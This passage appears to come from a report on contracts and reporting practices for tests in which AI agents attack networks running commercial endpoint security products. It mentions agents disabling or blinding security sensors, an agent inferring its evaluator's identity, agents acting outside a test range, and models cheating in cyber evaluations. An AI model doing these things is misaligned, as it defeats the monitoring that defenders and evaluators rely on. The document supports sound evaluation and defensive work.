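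Vendors are right to care about the settings. NSS Labs had to withdraw its CrowdStrike results partly because it had not properly enabled the product's prevention features. The assessor can let the vendor propose the settings, as long as ordinary customers can use them and the vendor would recommend them to a company the size of the one simulated in the range. Before the first run, the vendor should confirm in writing that the product is set up correctly.

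A product that raises an alert on everything would score 40 out of 40, so the assessor should also measure false alarms. AV-Comparatives' 2026 test includes harmless administrative work for this purpose. The assessor could run the product for a day with scripted staff activity and no agent, then report the number of alerts beside the detection rate. If the budget allows, forty more runs on default settings would show how much the vendor's tuning matters. They would cost about $6,700 in model usage at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy.

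Vendors need less notice than they ask for. AV-Comparatives doesn't tell them the exact timing or the details of the attacks. According to SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*, its PIVOT testing doesn't reveal which hacking groups it imitates until testing ends. An AI assessor could tell the vendor the quarter of the test and that the attacker is an AI agent, but withhold the network's layout and the model's name. The vendor may recognise the test once telemetry starts to arrive, so the secrecy mainly protects the early runs.

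Agreeing on the settings does not keep the product's behaviour the same. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, tested Microsoft Defender XDR on a range of eight machines. Their attacker was NodeZero, an autonomous penetration-testing product sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai. One component of Defender restricts user accounts automatically. It produced 111 blocking events in a test on 18 May 2026 and 991 two days later with the same settings.

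The researchers' own earlier runs may have been part of the cause. Old alerts raised the machines' risk scores, and in some early trials Defender then cut off the attacker so quickly that the runs recorded almost nothing. The researchers began clearing alerts, isolation and risk scores between runs, and the next two starting tests produced 2 and 71 events. In one later trial, the count still rose from 71 to 924, although the AI agent choosing Defender's settings had switched on no new protection.

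The May tests would have looked identical to a reader who saw only the settings. The agreement should therefore let the assessor record the sensor's version, open alerts, isolated machines and restricted accounts before every run, and require the vendor to report the date of any change it makes on its side. The vendor can also help with resets. Prinos and Brush could release restricted accounts only by hand in Microsoft's web portal, which would be tedious over 40 runs.

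The vendor's engineers can also prevent mistakes in counting. For some of Defender's rules, Microsoft records each process only once an hour. For two such rules, Prinos and Brush found no block within a minute of a matching attack step, and the typical gap was 8 to 24 minutes. An assessor counting only alerts within a minute would have concluded that neither rule caught anything. In fact, one had reacted mostly to harmless Windows activity, and the other largely to processes the attacker had started.

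### Attack traces and early warning of bypasses

Vendors want records of the attacks their products missed. AV-Comparatives gives every vendor details of the scenarios its product missed, and SE Labs says showing vendors their PIVOT results before publication will help them find gaps. Assessors should grant this request more readily than almost any other, because the records help the vendor protect its other customers.

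The vendor should not receive the traces before the last run, and the traces should not be too specific. If the vendor wrote a detection for a particular server name in the range, its next score would improve without making any real company safer. AV-Comparatives withheld attack samples made with commercial hacking tools because the tools' licences required it. It says the restriction is meant to stop vendors from concentrating on the tools instead of the techniques.

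After the last run, an AI assessor could give the vendor a description of each missed technique, the time it happened and the affected machine's logs, with the range's names replaced. The prompts and the model's written reasoning would stay with the assessor and the developer. If the assessor wants to reuse the range, it should not hand over the agent's whole route, but it could demonstrate the missed techniques on a small network built for that purpose. The vendor will already hold its own telemetry from the test, so the contract must also limit how the vendor uses that data.

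The assessor should report a bypass within two working days of confirming it, rather than waiting for the last run, because all the vendor's customers are exposed until the vendor fixes it. The contract could define a bypass as a repeatable way to switch off or blind the sensor that would also work against other customers. An ordinary missed detection would not count.

The vendor may then change the product in the middle of the test. If it can leave the old version running in the range, the test can continue as planned. Otherwise the assessor should report the runs before and after the fix separately. Two groups of 25 and 15 runs give less precise figures than 40 runs against one version, but a combined figure wouldn't describe either version.

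Vendors will also want publication to wait until the flaw is fixed. Without a deadline, this gives them another veto, because they decide when the fix is finished. Fixes can also be slow even when a vendor acts in good faith. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. To give the vendor time without letting it delay publication indefinitely, the agreement could hold back the technical details until the flaw is fixed or 90 days have passed, whichever comes first. Ninety days is a common period among people who research software flaws.

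The assessor should publish the alert rate on time, along with the number of runs in which an agent disabled the sensor. An attacker couldn't learn from either figure how to disable it. A vendor could object that merely knowing the sensor can be disabled would encourage attackers to look for the flaw. That is a fair point if the assessor names the product, and the assessor could then hold back the number of runs in which the sensor was disabled until the same deadline.

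### Feedback, publicity and money

Vendors want to use testers' feedback without owing anything for it. CrowdStrike may use customers' suggestions for any purpose without payment or credit, but promises not to name the customer publicly as the source. It also treats the suggestions as non-confidential, so an engineer who describes an unreleased model's behaviour in a support request could be giving away the developer's secrets.

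SentinelOne already owns feedback on trial products. Where a customer can't transfer ownership, SentinelOne gets an exclusive and perpetual licence instead, which may be worse for an assessor. An exclusive licence normally bars everyone else from using the feedback, arguably including the person who wrote it. An institute that told SentinelOne its product had missed a password theft could then need SentinelOne's permission to publish its own wording.

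A better term would give the vendor a free, non-exclusive right to use any suggestion. It would also state that test results, run records and the draft report are not feedback, and that anything about the model stays confidential until its developer releases it.

Free software may come with an obligation to advertise it. Under Splunk's *General Terms* of August 2021, a non-profit that accepted a donated licence agreed to publish a press release and a case study and to give an interview for a video if Splunk asked. Splunk would draft the text, and the non-profit could not unreasonably refuse to approve it. Splunk could use the non-profit's name and logo in sales material without asking. Those terms are five years old and covered only donated licences, but an assessor that accepts free software should expect similar requests.

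An institute that has appeared in a vendor's video will find it awkward to report that the product missed 28 of 40 attacks. Readers may take the logo as an endorsement. Vendors advertise good results even without a publicity clause. Microsoft was still using its MITRE results to promote Defender XDR in December 2024, six months before it withdrew from the evaluations, and CrowdStrike advertises "100% Protection and Accuracy" in an SE Labs test. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its product alerted on all 40 runs and leave out that the agent reached its goal in 35 of them.

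The assessor should not agree to do any publicity itself. It can let the vendor quote full sentences from the published report with a link, as anyone else may, but should not let the vendor use its logo or imply its approval. If the vendor quotes the report selectively, the assessor should be free to correct the vendor in public.

Vendors pay to take part in MITRE's evaluations, but a vendor that lends engineers to an institute may want payment for their time. A daily rate is unlikely to do any harm if the institute owes it regardless of the result.

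A free licence deserves more caution, because an assessor that couldn't afford its next test without one has a reason to go easy on the vendor. A year of CrowdStrike's managed service for 1,000 endpoints, for example, is worth £240,000 at list price. A free licence can also leave the assessor with little protection if something goes wrong. SentinelOne, for example, limits its liability for free trial products to $100. Buying the licence at a price agreed before the test is the cleanest option. An assessor without the budget could accept free licences from all the vendors in a comparison on identical terms, for a period that the vendors can't shorten, and publish the licences' list value.

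### Access to AI models and the assessor's knowledge

Security vendors want early access to AI models that can attack networks, and some already have it. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. The launch partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft, Cisco, Broadcom and Google, and more than 40 other organisations received access. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, which must meet its security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

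This weakens an assessor's position with the largest vendors, which don't need the assessor to get them a model. But the partners have mainly used Mythos Preview to scan their own code for flaws. That doesn't show whether CrowdStrike's product would detect the model moving through a customer's network, so the programme does not replace a test.

An independent assessor rarely has the right to share a model with vendors. A developer that runs its own tests does, but it should be careful about offering access in exchange for permission to test. If one vendor can practise against the model for three months and another can't, a comparison between them partly measures the head start. A vendor that depends on the developer for access may also hesitate to complain about an unfair test, and the developer may be tempted to soften a poor result for a valued partner. Access should not depend on the vendor's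 consent to testing or on the result. Each vendor should declare which models it has used to develop its detections, and the assessor should publish these declarations.

An independent assessor can offer knowledge of AI attacks instead. AISI has watched agents take over a hardened network with endpoint protection running, and probably few vendors have seen as many complete attacks by the newest models. The subject also matters to the vendors' customers. Zorz reports that after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

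An assessor could offer every participating vendor a post-test briefing on how AI agents behave. It could also offer to repeat the test once the vendor has improved its product, and to publish both results. The second offer may be more attractive, because a vendor that did poorly the first time could then announce an improvement.

A public letter may also help an assessor negotiate. By the start of September 2026, more than 200 companies had signed a letter of 27 August about cyber defence in the age of AI. Its signatories endorsed measuring coverage, the speed of containment and whether fixes work, according to the CyberScoop commentary *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026). The letter sets no binding targets. An assessor should check whether the vendor signed it and, if so, point out that a test with AI attackers would measure the speed of containment.

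As of early December 2026, no security vendor and AI assessor appear to have announced an agreement that lets the assessor attack the vendor's product with AI agents and publish the results. AISI's partnership with Microsoft may be the closest, but it concerns evaluations of high-risk capabilities, and its announcement does not itself grant a licence. SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* advertises ranges with no bias towards any vendor's products and names no security vendor as a partner. Whoever negotiates the first such agreement will have no public example to work from.

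### A worked term sheet

A term sheet is a short list of agreed points that lawyers later turn into a contract. Suppose a government institute wants to run two AI models, one of them unreleased, 40 times each against one endpoint product. A contractor hosts the range, and the institute buys the licence itself. The entries on who would resist each point are estimates based on the vendors' standard terms and the demands they make elsewhere.

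| Term | What the parties agree | Who usually resists | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The institute may make up to 100 test runs with AI agents in the named range within 12 months. The contractor and the models' developers may see the results. The vendor's internal-use limits and bans on testing do not apply | The vendor, which would prefer one model and one date | Two models now, and others on 14 days' notice |
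| Interference with the sensor | Agents may try to stop, blind or remove the sensor on the range's machines. They may not attack the vendor's cloud, and the institute blocks every connection to it that the sensor does not need. The vendor will not suspend the account for permitted activity | The vendor, strongly | The institute tells agents to leave the sensor alone, stops any run in which one attacks it and reports those runs separately |
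| Version and configuration record | The vendor confirms the settings five working days before the first run. The institute saves the version, settings and open alerts before each run and may publish them. The vendor reports the date of every change on its side | The vendor, which may not want attackers to see the settings | The institute publishes the version and a summary, and an independent expert keeps the full record |
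| Telemetry | Until the last run, the vendor uses the test's telemetry only to operate the product. Afterwards it may build detections, but it may not publish the attack, train AI models on it or share it | The vendor, whose systems may pool data automatically | The vendor marks the account as a test and reports the date of any detection it builds from the data |
| Review and reply | The vendor sees the passages about its product, with the evidence, 30 days before publication. The institute corrects factual errors and prints a reply of up to 500 words. The vendor can't stop publication | The vendor, over the missing veto. The institute, over the 30 days | An outside expert settles factual disputes within the 30 days. The period falls to 10 days if a model's release is close |
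| Unpatched bypasses | The institute reports a bypass within two working days. It withholds technical details until the vendor fixes the flaw or 90 days pass, whichever comes first | The vendor, which wants to wait for the fix | One extension of 30 days if the vendor can show a fix in testing |
| Naming | The vendor chooses before the first run whether the report names it, and cannot change its mind | The vendor, which wants to choose after seeing the result | Every product is anonymous in public, and the institute names them privately to other public authorities |
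| Funding disclosure | The report states what the institute paid, the list value of anything free, and any partnership or model access that links the parties | The vendor, over its discounts | The report says "free" or "discounted" and gives the list price |
| Liability cap | Each side pays at most £100,000 in total. Neither can claim for lost sales, reputation or share price. The cap does not cover deliberate early disclosure of a bypass | The vendor, which wants no cap when a customer breaks its restrictions | A cap of £1 million for breaches of confidentiality, and £100,000 for everything else |
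| Precedence | The agreement overrides the standard terms, later editions of them and anything that someone accepts during installation. It lists the clauses it replaces and continues after the subscription ends | The vendor's lawyers | A signed amendment that covers only testing, publication, confidentiality and suspension |

The vendor is likely to argue hardest about interference with the sensor. It has much less reason to protect the sensor on a machine that the institute will erase the next day than to keep agents out of its cloud. Other customers depend on that cloud, and agents in an AISI test acted against real people and organisations in July 2026. The institute should be able to stop any run at once and promise to call a named person at the vendor if an agent gets out of the range.

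The fallback for this term makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose agents attack the sensor in 8 of 40 runs, the institute stops those runs before any alert, and the product alerts on 12 of the other 32. Its alert rate on completed runs is 37.5%. But the product might have alerted on none or all of the 8 stopped runs if they had continued, so the rate over all 40 runs could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. The institute should report that range.

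Thirty days is long enough for a vendor to check the evidence and have its lawyers approve a reply. If the institute sends the draft on 15 March, it can publish on 14 April. It should ask for the reply by 7 April so that it has a week to correct mistakes. If no reply arrives, it should publish without one. The review period should apply only to the public report. The institute must be free to brief ministers and the model's developer immediately, particularly if the developer is deciding whether to release the model.

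A vendor may refuse to share alerts with the model's developer if the developer also sells security software. The institute can then give the developer the number and timing of alerts but not their text, so the developer still learns at which point in the attack its model set off an alarm. The institute also has to keep the security product's messages out of the agent's view.

The liability cap should be a fixed sum because vendors often base theirs on the fees paid, which would make the cap zero under a free licence. A small contractor or university might need a cap below £100,000, or insurance. For any assessor, the ban on claims for lost sales and reputation matters more than the amount of the cap, because a vendor that dislikes an accurate report would otherwise seek damages for those losses. The vendor should also promise not to bring such claims against individual staff or students.

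The other nine terms depend on precedence, which is easy to leave until the end, when everyone is tired of negotiating. The vendor itself has to sign, even if a reseller handles the purchase.

Before the first meeting, the institute should decide what it won't give up, including publication without a veto, a decision on naming before the results exist, and ownership of its own data. It can be flexible about the length of the review, the publication of settings and the size of the cap. It can also offer the reply, the records of missed attacks and the repeat test early, since they require little from it and meet most of the vendor's legitimate concerns.

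The institute should send the same term sheet to at least two vendors and tell them that any improvement one obtains will apply to the others. This stops a vendor from negotiating an advantage in the comparison. It should also make the institute more careful about concessions, because it has to extend each one to every vendor.

If every vendor insists on a veto, the institute can still use a product whose terms don't ban publication. It might also accept a private test for the government's own use, as long as the contract lets it say publicly that it tested a commercial product and that the vendor barred it from publishing the results.

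## Reporting results when a vendor's product was in the test

AI assessors have so far reported little about the security software in their ranges. Most ranges had none until late 2026, and when one did, the assessor usually described only the type of software. An assessor with a commercial product in its range therefore has few published examples to follow.

### What published evaluations disclose

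UK AISI describes its two earlier ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, as small, undefended enterprise networks, so it had no vendor's product to name. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI repeated this description as a warning about its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 32-step results that CAISI and AISI published jointly in July 2026 also come from The Last Ones.

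Zero Energy had endpoint protection. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as "threat-modelled" and "security design reviewed", and Zorz lists its defences by type without naming a product or vendor. These summaries don't show whether the endpoint protection was free or paid software. AISI's full technical report may give the product's name, version and licence terms. The range had no cloud services, which suggests that the product worked without its vendor's cloud. If so, the models faced a weaker defence than "endpoint protection" implies.

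AISI was more open about the range's other weaknesses. For example, it disclosed that the machines had no security patches from September 2026 or later.

AI developers describe a new model's abilities and risks in a system card, which draws partly on evidence from outside evaluators. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that the model scored 52% on "Evasion" tasks, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular doesn't explain which defences the models had to evade. Readers can tell from the scores that the two models performed about equally, but not whether either would get past a product that a bank uses.

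The missing description matters because developers' safety thresholds depend on it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model can reach the "Critical" level by carrying out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. GPT-6 Astra, given only an objective, took over Zero Energy, which AISI had hardened. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw did not extend to "fully hardened targets". Both findings may be right, but readers can't reconcile them without knowing which defences each body meant by "hardened".

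Range builders disclose even less. SpecterOps' page about AI ranges mentions no defensive product, although the company offers to build scenarios around a client's chosen technology. BetaNews' *New AI cyber range launches to test autonomous AI agents* reports that the training company Hack The Box has an AI range with thousands of offensive and defensive targets, but it names no defensive product either. Hack The Box's *Continuous AI evaluations* also promotes the range to security vendors as a place to test their own AI products, and mentions Splunk, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. An assessor renting such a range should ask whether the builder does business with the vendor of any product in it. SecurityBrief reports that SimSpace, another builder, lets customers connect their own tools and sensors, so readers cannot infer a range's defences from its name.

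Academic teams have mostly used open source tools, which they can name freely. Prinos and Brush describe the defenders' tools in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) as open source. Attackers in that study succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases on static networks, and in 0% to 55% once AI defenders took part. An attack success rate therefore means little unless readers know the defences.

The table records what the announcements and summaries disclose. The full reports may add more.

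| Evaluation or range | Security product | Licence or security vendor's role |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, AISI and CAISI | Absent | Not applicable |
| Zero Energy, AISI | Type only | None disclosed |
| Irregular's GPT-6 Astra tests | Not described | None disclosed. OpenAI's involvement is stated |
| Prinos and Brush | Microsoft Defender XDR, with settings | No role for Microsoft in the description of the set-up |
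| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | AI defenders with open source tools | None disclosed |
| *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges | Type only, including honeypots (decoy systems) | None disclosed |
| SpecterOps' AI ranges | Absent from its page | None disclosed |
| Hack The Box's AI range | Not described | Names vendors as possible users |
| SimSpace | Whatever the customer connects | Depends on the customer |

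Prinos and Brush are the only authors here who name a commercial endpoint product. They don't say whether Microsoft consented, though one sentence would have been enough to do so. They may have had permission, because their employer may have its own agreement with Microsoft, and companies seldom publish such agreements.

### Five ways to report the result

If a vendor's terms ban publishing "any performance information", as SentinelOne's do, an assessor that has counted alerts has five ways to report them. Only one clearly complies without an argument about what the ban covers.

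| Option | What a reader can conclude | What a reader can't conclude | Does it satisfy the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the product, with consent | How this version, with these settings, did against this agent | How other products or settings would do | Yes, if the signed consent covers the figures and the name |
| Call it "Product A" | That one real product did this well | Which customers are exposed | No, unless the vendor agrees |
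| Pool several products | Roughly how the group did | How any one product did | Probably not, unless every vendor agrees |
| Describe only the type | That the agent could or couldn't reach its goal with such software installed | Whether a defender would have noticed, if the alert count is missing | No with an alert count. Probably yes without one, if the product didn't block |
| Full results to regulators, summary to the public | Regulators can compare products. The public learns the regulator's or assessor's overall view | The public can't check that view | Only if the summary contains no performance information and the terms allow private disclosure |

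Naming the product also lets readers use the vendor's documentation to interpret the figures. Prinos and Brush could explain a puzzling lack of recorded blocks because Microsoft documents how often Defender records certain events. Readers could not check that explanation if the report left the product unnamed.

Pooling results can produce a rate that describes none of the products. If three products are tested in 40 runs each and alert on 12, 18 and 36 of them, the pooled rate is 55%, while the separate rates are 30%, 45% and 90%. The assessor should publish the lowest and highest rates alongside the pooled rate. When only two products are pooled, a vendor that can see its own product's alerts can estimate its rival's result. If the total is 30 alerts in 80 runs and one vendor sees 12 in its own cloud, it knows that the other product had about 18.

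If the terms also ban private disclosure, an institute inside a government department could argue that its own minister isn't a third party, but that argument wouldn't cover disclosure to a foreign regulator. If the vendor does allow a private report, the public summary should name the bodies that received the full results, so that journalists and legislators know whom to question.

### How anonymity fails

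An anonymous report can still reveal the vendor if it uses the product's own names for events or settings, because people who use the product every day recognise them. Defender XDR records an automatic restriction on a user account as an event whose name begins with "ContainedUser". Prinos and Brush needed those names to separate the product's automatic actions from the rules they had switched on, but printing them would identify Microsoft. Naming the setting "Extra Aggressive" in a methods section likewise points to CrowdStrike.

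Descriptions of how the product behaves can identify it too. If the assessor writes that staff had to release restricted accounts by hand in a web portal, or that the product logged some events only once an hour per process, a reader can search the vendors' public manuals for a match. Version numbers can also identify the product because vendors format them differently.

Calling a product "a leading endpoint product" leaves about six likely candidates. According to Prinos and Brush, six companies that Gartner ranked as leaders in 2025 together hold 57.7% of the enterprise endpoint market: Microsoft, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Palo Alto Networks, Trend Micro and Sophos. An assessor that asked four of them and publishes the names of the three that refused also reveals the fourth. If it anonymises the product, it should publish only the number of refusals. Public contract notices may also reveal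 what an institute bought and when.

If a report covers only two anonymous products, a vendor that reveals its own label also identifies the other vendor to anyone who knows which two took part. If Product A alerted on 36 of 40 runs and Product B on 12, the maker of Product A will want to advertise its result. The agreement should forbid vendors to reveal their labels without the assessor's consent, or the assessor should wait to report the results until it has at least four products.

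The agent's transcripts may also contain the name, because an agent in a range will often list the programs running on a machine, including the security product's sensor. AISI found in April 2026 that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures. Before sharing a transcript, the assessor should remove the brand name, the sensor's file and service names, and the web addresses of the vendor's cloud.

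To check whether a draft conceals the product's identity, the assessor can give it to two people who have worked with several endpoint products and took no part in the project, and ask them to guess which product was tested. With only six likely candidates, a correct guess could be luck, so the assessor should ask what gave the product away and rewrite that passage. An anonymous report can include a count of alerts, but an explanation of why the product missed an attack usually needs details that identify it, so some findings will have to be left out.

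### What to disclose

The table below applies whether or not the report names the product. Its last column shows how to give the same information without identifying the vendor.

| What to state | Why readers need it | Wording for an anonymous product |
|---|---|---|
| Product type, edition and version | Features depend on the edition. Prinos and Brush left out one blocking feature because automating it required a particular Microsoft licence | "The general release current on the first day of testing" |
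| Settings, and who chose them | MITRE's public results omit the specific changes vendors make to improve their scores, according to Prinos and Brush | "The vendor set all detections to their highest sensitivity" |
| Blocking or alert-only mode, and any automatic response | Defender's automatic component produced at least 85% of recorded blocks in six of Prinos and Brush's eight trials | "Alerts only, with automatic response off" |
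| Connection to the vendor's cloud | Prinos and Brush switched off Defender's cloud protection because Microsoft can change it at any time. This made the test steadier but less like a normal installation | "Connected throughout" |
| What counted as a detection | In Prinos and Brush's starting tests, Defender detected about 96% to 100% of attack events and prevented at most 3% | "At least one alert of medium severity or above about the agent's activity" |
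| Who read the alerts | An alert that nobody reads stops nothing | "No analyst monitored the range" |
| Resets and product changes | Old alerts or new detections can affect later runs | "The vendor reported one update, after run 22" |
| The vendor's role and payment | Readers can judge whether either side depended on the other | "The vendor checked the settings and received the list price" |
| Review rights used | A right to comment matters less than what changed | "The vendor requested two changes and the institute made one" |
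| Runs excluded and results withheld | AISI has reported cheating by models in all its cyber capability evaluations, so assessors may have reason to drop some runs | "The institute excluded no runs and withheld the text of the alerts" |

The definition of a detection is the easiest item to get wrong. Almost any agent will appear to be caught if the assessor counts every record the product makes, and almost none will if it counts only blocks. The assessor should settle the definition before the first run and report how soon after the agent's action an alert had to arrive to count.

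The assessor should also state when the vendor had no role, for example by writing "The vendor did not take part and has not commented." Readers then know that nobody from the company checked the settings, which weakens the result. The assessor should state that it had permission to publish, even if the contract is confidential.

### A model paragraph

Suppose the vendor allows the institute to publish alert counts but not the product's name. The paragraph below uses invented figures.

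> The institute ran the model as an attacking agent 40 times on a simulated company network of 50 Windows machines. Every machine had a commercial endpoint product, which the institute's agreement with the vendor permits it to test but not to name. The institute paid the list price for the product and used the general release current on the first day of testing. The product raised alerts without blocking activity and stayed connected to the vendor's cloud. No analyst monitored the network. The vendor proposed the settings, which are available to ordinary customers. In 12 runs (30%; 95% confidence interval 18% to 45%), the product raised at least one alert of medium severity or above about the agent's activity before the run ended. The agent reached its goal in 9 of these 12 runs and in 22 of the 28 undetected runs. The institute excluded no runs. A day of scripted staff activity without the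 agent produced three alerts of the same severity. The vendor reported one product update, made after run 22. The product alerted on 6 of the 22 runs before the update and 6 of the 18 after it. The vendor reviewed this passage for 30 days and requested two changes. The institute corrected a date but declined to remove the number of undetected runs. The vendor's unsigned reply appears in the annex. In two undetected runs, the agent disabled the sensor. The institute reported the method to the vendor on 3 March 2027 and will withhold it until the vendor fixes the flaw or until 1 June, whichever comes first. It has also withheld the text of the alerts.

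The paragraph reports detection separately from the agent's success. The agent succeeded in 75% of detected runs and 79% of undetected ones, but this doesn't show that the alerts were useless, because nobody acted on them. "Undetected" means only that the product raised no alert of the chosen severity. An analyst searching the product's records might still have found the agent.

If the agreement also forbids publishing the counts, the institute can still report the agent's progress and costs, and add two sentences about the product: "The range ran a commercial endpoint product in alert-only mode. The licence does not allow the institute to publish how the product performed." The press release should also leave out the product's performance, because a headline containing "evaded endpoint protection" would reveal it.
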